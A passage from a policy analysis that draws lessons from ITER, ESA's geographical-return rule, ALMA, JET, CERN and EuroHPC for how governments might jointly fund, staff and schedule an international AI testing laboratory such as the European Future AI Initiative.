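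In-kind contributions also make each member responsible for its own cost overruns. If the magnets with a credit of 100 units cost 150 to make, the member that makes them pays the whole extra 50 under ITER's system. If a common fund had bought them, the European Union would have paid almost 23 of the extra 50, and each other member about 4.5. A government that trusts its own industry more than other countries' will prefer ITER's system. That system also benefits the project, because a member that pays for its own overruns has a reason to keep them down.

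The same rule that makes a member careful with money on its own component also makes it unwilling to spend any to benefit another member's. In-kind contributions therefore do the least harm when the components are largely independent.

### What the members of an AI laboratory would bring

Computing time would probably be the largest in-kind contribution to an AI laboratory. Many governments already pay for supercomputers and could offer hours on them without asking parliament for new money. They are also getting used to opening these machines to foreigners. Canada has obtained access for its researchers and start-ups to Jupiter, a supercomputer in Germany, and to the other EU-funded supercomputers, as Loupia reported in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (2026).

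Members could also second staff, lending people who stay on their home employer's payroll. Polish technicians seconded to the European Spallation Source helped install and test its accelerator. AI safety research is more open-ended than that work, and a researcher who expects to go home in two years may avoid projects that need longer. The home institute also chooses whom to send, and it may be reluctant to part with its best people.

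Members could also contribute test suites (collections of tasks with a method for scoring a model's answers) and datasets. The European Commission's RAISE scheme, which is for AI in science generally, accepts contributions as varied as models, computing capacity, software licences, data and training from companies and foundations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026).

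A fixed credit would cause some trouble with each of these. If a member earned its credit on the day it delivered a test suite, it would have no reason to maintain it, even though tests go stale as models improve and as the answers leak into training data. Computing hours are a poor unit because chips differ in speed. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, can do about three times as many basic AI operations per second as its A100, from 2020. A member that offered ten million hours on A100s would earn the same credit as one that offered ten million on H100s, for about a third of the computation. Members would therefore have an incentive to contribute their old machines and keep the new ones.

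However, computing time, unlike reactor parts, has a market price. If a member's offer is poor, the laboratory can work out the value of the shortfall and rent computing time to cover it, provided it has some cash.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Europe is about to try something like this. On 2 December 2026, at a technology summit in Paris, seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a plan for a non-profit AI laboratory built from public computing power and private money. The seven are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, and the European Commission also takes part, according to the French presidency's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

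EFAI is a joint research laboratory to which governments contribute computing time, so it is relevant here even though it is not a safety laboratory. It aims to invent new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world, and to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese companies.

The private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports total initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. The private commitments average €160 million a year, which is a lot for a research institute but very little for a developer of frontier models. CFG's "CERN for AI" would spend €800 million in about a month.

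The computing contribution is 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. This figure deserves some caution because it comes from Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from a report by the French outlet FrenchWeb. It would keep about 11,400 chips running day and night all year. That is a little over twice the size of the largest "AI factory" that the European Union would fund in early 2025, and about a ninth the size of the private clusters then under construction.

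EFAI probably grew out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to start in early 2026. The two have similar names and research plans. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists world models, physical AI, reinforcement learning and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) among the earlier initiative's priorities. CFG approved of making the laboratory a public-private non-profit because it thought this would leave researchers free to pursue risky ideas. It also warned that what such a laboratory needs, including competitive salaries and efficient computing, was getting steadily more expensive.

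EFAI has an advisory committee whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS Research Institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). An advisory committee can recommend good research, but in-kind computing needs somebody with the power to decide whose job runs first when a national machine is busy, and to make a country replace the hours it has failed to deliver.

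EFAI's mixture of contributions is still more promising than ITER's. Governments supply the computing time, which is easy to value, and the private money can pay for salaries and whatever the public machines lack. If the private partners gave cash and the laboratory's managers could spend it freely, EFAI would start with the kind of common fund that ITER lacked for years. If the partners instead gave their own products and services, or reserved the money for particular projects, EFAI would lose most of that advantage.

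### Where the contributions would have to fit together

The damage that in-kind contributions do to an AI laboratory would depend largely on its interfaces.

Europe's public supercomputers don't all use the same make of chip. Jupiter runs on Nvidia chips. LUMI-AI, a machine planned for Finland, will use AMD chips, as Stanciuc reported in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (2026). Common AI software runs on both, but programmers often tune the most demanding parts for one make and have to rewrite them for the other. A laboratory that received half its computing hours on each machine would have to do some of its engineering twice.

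The laboratory could not easily combine the two machines either. When a model trains on thousands of chips, the chips have to exchange results constantly, and this is very hard to do quickly between Germany and Finland. Six million hours on one machine are therefore worth more to a laboratory that trains large models than a million hours on each of six. Evaluations are easier to divide. To put 50,000 questions to a model, the laboratory can send half to each machine and add up the results. The answers may differ a little, since different chips round numbers differently and a tiny difference can occasionally change a word, but testers can measure this by running some of the questions on both machines.

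The timing of the hours is a bigger worry for a laboratory that tests models. Suppose it had EFAI's 100 million hours, spread evenly over the year. If a company gave it two weeks to examine a new model before release, the laboratory could use only 3.8 million of those hours. National supercomputers have other users, who would dislike giving up their time at short notice. A laboratory with cash could rent extra chips for the two weeks.

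Security rules could cause more trouble than chips. Each national machine has its own procedures for approving users, inspecting software and recording what people do. Six machines could mean six approvals for the same test, and a member that tightened its rules partway through a study could stop it if the study depended on that member's machine. A company might allow its model's weights in one well-guarded building but probably not in six university computing centres. If it allowed only one site, the hours pledged on the other five machines would be useless for any work that needed the weights.

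The riskiest interface may be between test suites, because a mismatch there can go unnoticed, whereas a part with the wrong shape at ITER is discovered when somebody tries to weld it. Suppose two members contribute tests of whether a model can break into a computer system. One gives the model a single attempt at each task, and the other gives it ten and counts any success. A model that succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts would score 20 per cent on the first test and, if its attempts were independent, about 89 per cent on the second (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Both results are correct, but a minister who saw them side by side would think they described different models.

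The remedy is much cheaper than at ITER. Members can agree on a common format for tasks, scoring and records. Inspect, a free testing framework that Britain's AI safety institute released in 2024, already provides one. The laboratory could also run every contributed test on the same reference model before accepting it, as ITER's cable makers sent their samples to SULTAN.

Software also makes it easier to work around a member that refuses to change its contribution. Suppose that converting one member's test suite to the common format would take its engineers 20 weeks and save the other members 60. The member refuses, as in the pipe example. If the laboratory has the source code and a few engineers of its own, they can convert the suite themselves. Even if this takes them 30 weeks because they don't know the code, the project still saves 30 weeks overall. By contrast, ITER's central organisation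 could not have built a replacement vacuum vessel sector in its own workshop.

The computers don't have to be assembled from parts supplied by different members, because governments can pool money to buy a whole machine. The European Union's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, and six countries are doing this for the LUMI-AI supercomputer. EuroHPC placed a single contract worth €387.8 million (Helenius, 2026, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). One company, the French state-owned firm Bull, is responsible for making the whole machine work.

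## What happens when contracts and jobs are shared out by nationality?

A government that pays cash into a common fund avoids most of the problems with in-kind contributions, but its money may go to another country's firms. The European Space Agency (ESA) addresses this concern with geographical return, its rule that each member state's firms should receive contracts in proportion to what that state contributes. Members of other joint projects have bargained over sites and senior posts for much the same reason.

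### How geographical return works

The formula comes from ESA's founding treaty. JAXA's *Annex V*, the Japanese space agency's online copy of the treaty's industrial rules, defines a return coefficient for each member:

return coefficient = share of the weighted value of contracts ÷ share of contributions

ESA weights contracts by their technological interest. A euro of work on a new sensor might count in full, while a euro of concrete might count for much less. Without the weights, ESA could satisfy a member by giving its firms only construction work.

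Suppose all ESA contracts carry the same weight. One member contributes 20 per cent of the money, but its firms win 15 per cent of the contracts by value, so its coefficient is 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75. The other members together pay 80 per cent and receive 85 per cent, so their combined coefficient is about 1.06. Because the formula compares shares, ESA can raise one member's coefficient only by lowering another's.

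Ideally every member would have a coefficient of 1. The treaty lets ESA's council of member states set a minimum of 0.8 or higher, and the council has often chosen a higher one. ESA's *Strategic Initiative* (2010) gives minimums of 0.95 for the end of 2012 and 0.96 for the end of 2014. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* puts every member's actual return over five years at between 0.9 and 0.95. The treaty's formula makes it impossible for all members to be below 1 at once, so this figure probably describes either the lowest coefficients or the fraction of its money that a member gets back after ESA has paid its own running costs.

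Formal reviews take place every three years. If a member is below the minimum, the director general must propose how to correct the shortfall within a year under the normal contract rules. If that fails, the director general must make new proposals that give the correction priority over those rules.

ESA tries to avoid reaching that point. It says its invitations to tender often specify which countries' firms may bid, and that it audits companies to check where they actually do the work. In 2010 it also set aside €100 million over five years to build up industry in countries with persistent shortfalls.

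The rule is harder to satisfy because ESA applies it to each programme as well as overall. Suppose a country pays €10 million towards a rocket and €10 million towards a weather satellite, and its firms are good at instruments and bad at rockets. It would suit everybody to give them €20 million of work on the satellite, but a surplus in one programme can't offset a deficit in another, so ESA has to find them some rocket work.

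### What the rule costs

ESA could correct the shortfall in the example by moving 5 per cent of the contracts to the member's firms. If those firms charge 30 per cent more than the firms that would otherwise have won, the work would cost €65 million instead of €50 million. The extra €15 million would add 1.5 per cent to the budget (0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015).

This would actually overshoot, because the formula counts what ESA pays and takes no account of how much work it gets for the money.

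| | Member's contracts | All contracts | Member's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | €150m | €1,000m | 0.75 |
| ESA moves work worth €50m | €215m | €1,015m | 1.06 |
| ESA moves work worth €40m | €202m | €1,012m | 1.00 |

The more a member's firms charge, the less work they need to do to reach the target, which gives them a perverse incentive to raise prices.

An increase of 1.5 per cent would be easy to manage, but the guess of a 30 per cent price difference may be too low. When the French Senate's finance committee discussed the rule in June 2024, its chairman, Claude Raynal, pointed out that some countries have only one company able to work on a rocket. If ESA owes such a country a contract, that company can set its own terms. If it charged double, moving the same 5 per cent of contracts would add 5 per cent to the budget.

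*La politique spatiale française et européenne* (Rapin, 2024) notes that Europe's Ariane 6 rocket was about to make its first flight four years late. Senator Jean-François Rapin told the committee discussing his report that the two main causes were the pandemic and the endless exchanges between participating countries required by geographical return, ESA's rule for sharing out contracts by country. ESA says the rule causes it no problem, but Rapin doubts this.

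Ariane 6's delay is weaker evidence against the rule than it looks, because other large rockets of the same generation were also years late. The American company United Launch Alliance originally planned to fly Vulcan in 2019 but didn't until January 2024. Blue Origin's New Glenn was more than four years late, and Japan's H3 was about two years late. None of these programs had to divide contracts among a dozen governments. The rule may well have made Ariane 6 more expensive, but the delay alone doesn't show that.

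The most prominent critic of geographical return is Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who wrote a report on European competitiveness for the European Commission in 2024. According to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*, Draghi argued that Europe's rocket programmes had failed to respond to new technology, partly because of this rule and complex decision-making, and he recommended abolishing the rule in the short term. Harvard's Belfer Center makes the related complaint that the rule protects established national firms. If so, its greatest harm may be that it keeps better companies from being started, which would not appear in any budget.

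Nobody seems to have produced a reliable figure for the total extra cost of sharing out contracts by nationality. *Transport spatial* (2014), by the French auditors at the Cour des comptes, puts ESA's charge for managing its launcher programmes at 6.1 per cent of spending between 2003 and 2012. But that figure covers overhead, not how much more ESA paid for contracts because of nationality.

### The case for keeping it

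ESA's defenders say that governments would pay less without the rule. This is plausible because about 80 per cent of members' contributions to ESA go to optional programmes, so a government that expects no contracts from a new rocket can stay out.

Cuts in contributions by just a few members could cancel out the saving. In November 2025 Germany provided 23 per cent of members' contributions and France and Italy 16 per cent each, according to Science|Business' *ESA members agree €22 billion three-year budget*. If abolishing the rule saved 1.5 per cent but led Germany alone to cut its payment by a tenth, ESA would be worse off, because it would lose 2.3 per cent of its income. If the rule adds 10 per cent to costs, however, contributions would have to fall by about 9 per cent before ESA would be worse off without it.

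There is no direct evidence of how much governments would cut. ESPI's *The Draghi Report* (2024) says that the proposal does not adequately address the risk of losing members' money, and that the rule has given Europe more varied suppliers. ESPI, the European Space Policy Institute, is a think tank that ESA helped to found, so it is not neutral. Josef Aschbacher, ESA's director general, said after a council meeting in December 2024 that members had confirmed the rule was "absolutely important" to them. Governments would say this about a rule that guarantees them contracts whether or not they would leave without it.

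ESPI's better argument is that governments would still compete for work without a return coefficient. The European Union buys its own satellites without one, but governments applied direct political pressure when it ordered the IRIS² communications network. According to ESPI, the Union ended up with a single consortium, significant delays and a higher price. If governments went on fighting for the work in private, getting rid of the formula would save less than Draghi hoped. Publishing a coefficient at least lets every member see the others' returns.

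### Letting the money follow the contracts

Normally, governments promise money first and ESA then finds work for their firms. ESA's main idea for reform, which it calls "fair contribution", is to have firms compete first and then have governments adjust their payments to match the result.

Suppose two countries each offer €100 million for a new rocket. The first country's firms win €140 million of the work and the second's win €60 million. Under geographical return, ESA would have to shift €40 million of work to the second country. Under fair contribution, the first country would pay €140 million and the second €60 million. Both would then have a coefficient of 1, and the best bidders would keep their contracts. But the first country would have to find another €40 million, and if its finance ministry refused, the project would be short of money.

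The idea is not new. A meeting of ministers had already decided to make contributions more flexible in order to benefit from competition while keeping returns fair, according to ESA (1997). Progress since then has been slow:

- In June 2024 the council agreed to try simpler procurement on a few projects, as Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* (2024) reported.
- That autumn ESA proposed fair contribution for the European Launcher Challenge, a competition for new rocket companies.
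- In December 2024 a group of officials and industry representatives recommended keeping geographical return but applying it to fewer, broader categories of spending.
- In November 2025 France pressed the other members to revise the rule, according to ISS Tracker's *Diverging priorities shape opening day of ESA Ministerial 2025* (2025).

In *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting*, Aschbacher (2025) wrote that ESA "will also update" its return rules, so the main reform was still to come. The published results of the October 2026 council include no decision on that reform (ESA, 2026). Ministers meet again in Rome on 15 December, mainly to discuss space exploration.

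Even the Launcher Challenge is still closely tied to nationality. Germany, France, Spain and Britain provided most of the money, and each had its own rocket company competing. Rapin proposes a blunter change, either lowering the minimum coefficient to 0.5 or suspending the rule when a company's price is too far from ESA's target. The first option would require changing the treaty's annex. The second seems better because it would directly address the problem of a sole supplier setting its own price.

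### Three designs for the same dish

Members can also avoid arguing over a contract by each placing their own. The partners in ALMA, a radio telescope in the Chilean desert, did this. ALMA combines the signals from 66 dishes, 54 of which are 12 metres across and do the same job. The North American partners ordered 25 of these from the American firm Vertex in July 2005, and the European partners ordered 25 from a European consortium that December. Japan, which joined later, bought the other four from Mitsubishi Electric, along with the twelve smaller dishes. ALMA therefore has three designs of 12-metre dish.

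The American and European partners ordered dishes separately, and neither paid much extra to buy from its own industry, because the price of each dish was almost the same. The American order was worth about $169 million and the European one €147 million, or roughly $173 million at the time. People sometimes cite the separate orders as a costly blunder, and the partners did pay for separate sets of drawings, tools, tests and spare parts.

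Splitting the order caused the loss, because a manufacturer's price per unit usually falls as it makes more of the same thing. If doubling the order had cut the average price by a tenth, which is only a guess, buying all 50 from one firm would have saved around $34 million. That is between 2 and 3 per cent of the telescope's total cost of about $1.4 billion. Maintaining several designs for decades will add to the loss.

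Using three suppliers also protected the partners against delay by any one of them. The European dishes were the last to arrive, and the first of them was ready only in 2011. Astronomers began observing that September with 16 dishes, most of them from the other two suppliers. If a single supplier had been building all the dishes and had run that late, they would have had to wait. The arrangement worked because every design had to meet the same specification and carry the same receivers, so the dishes could be used interchangeably.

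### The price of ITER's site

A site is harder to divide among countries than an order for dishes. In December 2003 the six parties then planning ITER met near Washington to choose between Cadarache in France and Rokkasho in Japan. China and Russia supported the European Union's bid, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan's. This even split stalled the project for eighteen months.

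The European Union won the right to host the ITER fusion reactor in June 2005 by offering Japan generous terms. Japan would contribute about 10 per cent of the construction cost but receive about 20 per cent of the staff posts, a return coefficient of 2 for jobs. Europe also gave Japanese firms some of its own industrial work and agreed to pay about half the cost of new fusion research facilities in Japan.

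Japan also won the right to name ITER's first director general, and chose Kaname Ikeda, a diplomat who had trained as a nuclear engineer. The members later let Japan name his successor, the fusion scientist Osamu Motojima, who took over in 2010. For almost a decade, one of the most difficult management jobs in international science was open only to Japanese candidates. Japan has excellent fusion scientists, but few people anywhere have run a project of this kind, and the rule excluded nearly all of them.

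Nationality also affected posts below the director, although the people involved disagree about how much. Motojima told Physics Today (*Turmoil at ITER continues*, 2014) that he could not always appoint the best-qualified person to a key post regardless of nationality. Robert Iotti, the American who chaired ITER's council, replied that Motojima had always had that power but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. The article appeared soon after a harsh outside review of ITER's management, when each man had a reason to blame somebody else.

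They do agree that the pressure existed. Iotti's answer is less reassuring than he may have intended, because a director who can formally refuse a government's candidate still depends on that government for parts, money and votes. The right to refuse may be worth little unless the council will defend a director who uses it.

### Unequal pay at JET

At JET, a European fusion experiment near Oxford, the problem was unequal pay. Under its statutes, staff from the host organisation, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, stayed on the authority's payroll, while colleagues from elsewhere in Europe became temporary employees of the European Commission. A physicist employed by the authority could earn about half as much as a Commission employee doing the same job.

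The British staff went to court, and in 1987 the European Court of Justice ruled against them, accepting that the authority's special position as host justified the difference. In 1996 a lower European court sided with a later group of staff, finding that this justification no longer held because governments had prolonged the project. In 2004, nearly five years after the organisation that ran JET had closed, the lower court ruled that the Commission owed compensation to former British employees.

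This system began as a convenient way to borrow staff from the institute next door and was not meant to insult the British. JET did very good science throughout and set a record for fusion power in 1997, so unequal pay evidently didn't ruin the laboratory.

Unequal pay could do more damage at an AI laboratory than at JET, because AI staff have better offers elsewhere. In a team with a seconded civil servant, a researcher on the laboratory's own payroll and an engineer on loan from an AI company, the engineer might earn several times as much as the civil servant. A JET physicist who resented the pay had few other places to study a large fusion plasma, but a good AI researcher could be working for a company within weeks.

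### What the members of an AI laboratory would divide

A testing laboratory would probably have less trouble with contracts than ESA does. Most of its non-payroll spending might go on computing, and most countries have no company that makes leading AI chips. If the laboratory placed €100 million of contracts and €60 million went to chip and cloud companies outside its member countries, a rule like ESA's would apply only to the other €40 million, because ESA's formula covers only contracts that go to members.

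The remaining €40 million would pay for things like security, test software and specialist advice, where it matters most who does the work. A return rule would interfere with these skilled contracts while leaving the standard purchases alone. But a member that has a computer manufacturer or a cloud company will want the larger contract as well.

The members would also compete to host the laboratory. A data centre employs few people for its cost, so local jobs would matter less than they did at ITER. Control might matter more, since the host's courts and police would have authority over a building that could contain the weights of somebody else's model. But unlike ITER, the laboratory would not have to wait eighteen months for a decision on its site, because it could rent offices and computing power and start work while the governments argued.

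Where a laboratory puts its staff matters more than where it puts its computers. When Brexit forced the European Medicines Agency to leave London, 19 cities offered to host it. In a staff survey, at least 65 per cent said they would probably move if the agency went to any one of five cities, but fewer than 30 per cent said so for any of eight others. The two finalists, Amsterdam and Milan, happened to be among the popular five, and ministers settled a tied vote between them by drawing lots. An AI laboratory that put its researchers in an unpopular city to please a member could lose more from that than from years of overpriced contracts.

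Nationality could also restrict whom the laboratory hires. Many of the people who have tested frontier models are American or British, and neither country is among the September signatories of the Finnish president's call. If those signatories founded a laboratory and hired only their own citizens, they would turn away much of the talent they need.

The tests themselves would be the worst thing to share out by nationality. Members might agree that one leads on biological weapons, another on cyberattacks and a third on deception by AI systems. That would be fine if each were the best at its topic. In a joint testing exercise in 2025, Britain's AI safety institute led the work on cybersecurity and Singapore's led on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, which seems a sensible use of what each could offer. The danger comes when a member demands a topic because it has paid for one.

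Suppose a model has ten dangerous capabilities in some field. The best team would find nine of them, while the team whose country is due the next contract would find six. Choosing the weaker team raises the number of missed dangers from one to four. When ESA buys from a more expensive supplier, it can see the extra cost in its accounts. The AI laboratory would receive a professional report with six findings and might never learn about the other four.

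Duplication, which was mostly a waste at ALMA, could help here. If both teams tested the model and their mistakes were independent, both would miss a given danger only 4 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04), compared with 10 per cent for the better team alone. But their mistakes would overlap, because testers read the same papers and try similar tricks. Two teams would also need twice the staff and perhaps twice the access to the model. Still, if a member insists on testing for biological weapons, making its team the second one does much less harm than making it the only one.

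Governments will want something in return for their money, and some benefits are safer to share out by nationality than others. At its November 2025 meeting, ESA took steps towards new centres in Poland and Norway. An extra office adds running costs and makes meetings more awkward, but it need not affect who designs a spacecraft. An AI laboratory could likewise offer its members training centres, conferences and even a standard data centre, which any competent country could host about equally well. CERN also has a return rule, though a looser one than ESA's, and can still choose its physicists on scientific merit.

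## Why do joint projects run late, and would an AI laboratory?

ITER's members once expected to be running experiments by 2020 at the latest, but now plan to start research in 2034. A fusion laboratory can survive a delay like this because the hot gas it studies will behave the same way whenever the machine is ready. An AI laboratory would study products that companies replace every few months, so opening late could hurt it more than going over budget.

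### ITER's dates and costs

Managers measure a project against its baseline, the agreed scope, schedule and cost. The table shows ITER's original plan and its two biggest revisions.

| Plan | First operation | Full plasma current | Deuterium-tritium fusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2016 to 2020, depending on the account | – | – | About $10 billion |
| 2016 baseline | 2025 (a brief test) | 2033 | 2035 | $5.2 billion more |
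| 2024 baseline | 2034 (start of research) | 2036 | 2039 | Another $5.2 billion (about €5 billion) |

Deuterium and tritium are the heavy forms of hydrogen that a fusion power station would use as fuel. The costs come from the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), a briefing for American legislators. Most of the later dates come from ITER (2024), the project's summary of its new plan.

Accounts of the original schedule differ. The Congressional Research Service says construction was to end in 2016 and experiments were to start in 2020, while World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives 2018 as the target for first plasma, when the machine first turns gas into the hot, electrically charged state that fusion needs. The original cost is also unclear. Elsewhere, the same congressional briefing gives it as $12 billion, or about $18 billion in 2023 dollars.

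The slip from 2025 to 2034 overstates ITER's delay. The operators would have run the 2025 test at less than 1 per cent of full current, then stopped for more years of assembly. ITER now concedes that the test would have had "relatively minimal scientific value". Under the 2024 plan, ITER will skip it and start with a more complete machine, so full current is scheduled only three years later than before, and deuterium-tritium fusion four years later.

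ITER's main goal is to produce ten times as much fusion power as the operators put in to heat the plasma. In *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development*, Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, gives 2044 as the target date. The treaty behind the project expires in 2042. The members can extend it by ten years, but the new plan runs to 2059.

Individual members' costs have grown faster than the totals in the table suggest. In 2005 the United States expected to spend $1.122 billion and finish in 2013. By 2014 it expected to spend $3.915 billion and finish in 2032, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program* (2014). The estimate is now $6.5 billion in 2023 dollars, with the last payments in 2040. Inflation explains only part of the increase. An official 2008 estimate was equivalent to $2.1 billion to $3.2 billion in 2023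 dollars, so the real cost has at least doubled.

The extra €5 billion in the table probably leaves out much of what members will spend on their own parts. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the European Union's spending, reported in 2025 that the estimated cost of completing Europe's share had risen from €21.2 billion to €25.8 billion in a year, mainly because of the new baseline. That is an increase of about €4.2 billion after inflation, whereas Europe's 45 per cent share of the €5 billion would be only €2.3 billion.

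ITER's council has endorsed the 2024 baseline as a working plan, but the European Court of Auditors noted that the council had not formally approved it.

### What made ITER late

No audit has divided ITER's delay among its causes, so any ranking of them is a judgement. The best clues are when the dates slipped and what was happening at the time.

Starting with an unfinished design probably did the most damage. The members signed a treaty, divided up the parts and set a completion date while engineers were still designing the reactor. *Fusion Energy* (2014), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, examined why the American cost estimate had grown by almost $3 billion. The Department of Energy said one reason was that hardware became more expensive as the designs and requirements became more detailed.

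Engineers were still making large changes in 2024, when ITER decided to line the reactor with tungsten instead of beryllium. Beryllium is toxic and wears away more quickly, so the change may well be right, but it adds about $1 billion. Plasma tolerates roughly a thousand times less tungsten than beryllium, and ITER needs 48 more gyrotrons, which are powerful microwave generators, to keep the plasma hot enough. Manufacturers had also finished more than half of the steel blocks behind the lining, and Barabaschi says designers are now varying the thickness of the new panels to fit them.

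The early estimates also lacked binding offers from industry. Companies had advised the designers on prices, but none had agreed to build a vacuum vessel for the sum in the plan. Even Europe's 2010 estimate was far too low. By 2018 its construction costs had risen by 82 per cent, according to Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors concerns* (2018). The lack of binding offers matters a little less than the unfinished design, because firm prices for the wrong parts would not have helped much.

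ITER also started without any contingency, meaning time or money set aside for problems nobody can foresee. Hans-Henrich Altfeld, who ran its project control office, explains in ITER's *Managing risk in a first-of-a-kind project* that some members considered a reserve good practice, especially for a new kind of machine. Others thought people would be certain to use up any reserve they were given, and their view prevailed.

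Joint projects need a reserve more than most, because assembly often has to wait for the last contributor. If seven members must each deliver a part, each has a 90 per cent chance of being on time, and their delays are independent, all seven will be on time only 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). If a few spare months raised each member's chance to 98 per cent, the chance of all seven being on time would rise to 87 per cent. As the sceptics argued, a supplier that knows about the spare months may use them. The central organisation can reduce that risk by holding the reserve itself and releasing it only for real problems. Still, the lack of a reserve ranks only third here, because no ordinary reserve would have covered a slip of fourteen years or more.

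Another possible cause is the difficulty of making first-of-a-kind parts. The superconducting magnets were certainly difficult and took about 17 years to make, but six members shared the work and finished it in 2025. Assembly stopped in 2022 because of more ordinary defects, distorted edges and corroded pipes.

The pandemic ranks last among the causes of delay. It closed factories, held up shipping and made inspections harder, but ITER had postponed first plasma to 2025 four years before the pandemic began, and by then the American cost estimate had more than tripled. By October 2020, only months after the first lockdowns, ITER was telling its members that it could not meet the 2025 date either.

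Most of these causes could also delay a national project. In a joint project, however, members also can't plan their own work until they trust each other's dates. GAO found that the Department of Energy could not set a firm cost and schedule for the American parts of ITER because the international schedule was unreliable. But that schedule depended on when the United States and the other members would deliver their parts. The department approved a baseline for the first phase of its work in 2017, but did not approve one for all of it until 2023, seventeen years after the members signed the treaty. Six months later, ITER proposed a new international schedule. The department still expected to stay within its $6.5 billion baseline because it had included a contingency.

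### How assembly got ahead of schedule

ITER is now about six months ahead of its new baseline, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). Engineers lowered the seventh of the reactor core's nine modules, each built around one sector of the vacuum vessel, into place on 25 and 26 November 2026. Luo (2026), in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that ITER expects to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027 and that all the large parts for the core have reached the site.

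The biggest change is that each module now takes less time to assemble. The first took 18 months in 2021 and 2022, and engineers later had to remove it for repair, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Record performance brings ITER assembly back on track*. The first two under the new baseline took about seven months each. During the repairs, the teams rechecked their instructions and worked out what had gone wrong the first time. They also ordered a second machine for tilting the heavy parts upright, so they could prepare two at once.

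Managers also reorganised the staff, revised the main contracts and repaired relations with the French nuclear regulator. They now check progress every month. According to ITER, the project had reached 192 major milestones by the end of June 2026, compared with 188 planned.

Being six months ahead is a good result, but the schedule is new and much later than the old one, and the teams have not yet started welding the nine sections together. They also got faster at a job they were repeating, and much of the remaining work at ITER will happen only once. A laboratory that tested one AI model after another would have more chances to improve through repetition.

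### Founding, building and the first useful result

ITER went through more than twenty years of negotiation and design work before its treaty, starting after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea at a summit in 1985. Most accounts of its delay begin with the treaty and leave those years out. For an AI laboratory, the time before the formal start could easily be the longest part.

The table separates founding time (agreeing on the legal form, money, site and director) from the time it takes to produce something useful afterwards.

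| Project | Public proposal | Formal start | First useful result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | November 1985 | October 2007 | 2034 (planned start of research) | About 49 years |
| CERN | June 1950 | September 1954 | August 1957 (first accelerator) | 7 years |
| EuroHPC | March 2017 | October 2018 | April 2021 (first supercomputer) | 4 years |
| UK AI Safety Institute | April 2023 | November 2023 | May 2024 (first published tests) | 13 months |

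CERN shows that a treaty need not take decades. It helped that the founders set up a provisional council in 1952 instead of waiting for every parliament. The council chose Geneva as the site and had people designing accelerators before the treaty came into force.

EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputer body, is the closest computing precedent. It is a Joint Undertaking, the legal form that CFG recommends for its "CERN for AI". Seven countries announced the plan in March 2017, and the Union created the body in October 2018 under its existing powers, without a new treaty. The first machine, Vega in Slovenia, opened two and a half years later. Larger ones followed in Finland and Italy in 2022 and in Spain at the end of 2023. Jupiter, in Germany, opened in September 2025, almost seven years after EuroHPC was created.

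These computers came from commercial suppliers, so EuroHPC had few of ITER's engineering problems. It still had to choose sites, agree on who would pay, run tenders, prepare buildings and install the machines.

EuroHPC moved faster on a new task once it had been set up. In 2024 the European Union changed EuroHPC's rules so that it could fund "AI factories". EuroHPC invited applications in September and chose seven sites in December, but it had to postpone or cancel other projects to find the money. Getting the computers took longer, and EuroHPC did not select a supplier for the Finnish site's new machine until 2026.

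EuroHPC was also short of staff. The European Commission had given it 39 extra posts to fill by the end of 2023, but the European Court of Auditors found that 14 were still empty a year later. EuroHPC had a cash surplus of €905 million at the time, so a lack of money evidently wasn't the cause. An AI laboratory's posts could be even harder to fill.

Britain was much quicker. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. It turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. In May 2024 the institute published its first test results, on five unnamed models.

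One government could make these decisions without asking anyone else to ratify them. An existing ministry provided the legal identity, the payroll and the first offices, and the staff could test models without first building a supercomputer. London's large number of AI researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, also gave Britain an unusual advantage. A country without such a city might have taken longer.

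The comparison with EuroHPC isn't entirely fair, because testing a few models is a smaller job than installing supercomputers, and a joint laboratory could choose to start with the testing.

Any forecast is rough, because there are only one or two cases of each kind. If the founders insist on a new treaty, opening within four years would be a good result. If they used existing European law, they might need a year and a half. After that, a laboratory that rented its computing power could be testing models within months, while one that wanted its own supercomputer might wait another two or three years. The European Future AI Initiative, which plans to use its members' existing machines, hopes to start in the second quarter of 2027.

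Governments that need a success to announce may also be tempted to open the laboratory before it can do anything useful. ITER's abandoned 2025 test would have met a deadline but left scientists waiting years for a working machine. An AI laboratory could likewise meet its deadline by holding an opening ceremony and publishing a token test of an old model.

### How far AI would move in the meantime

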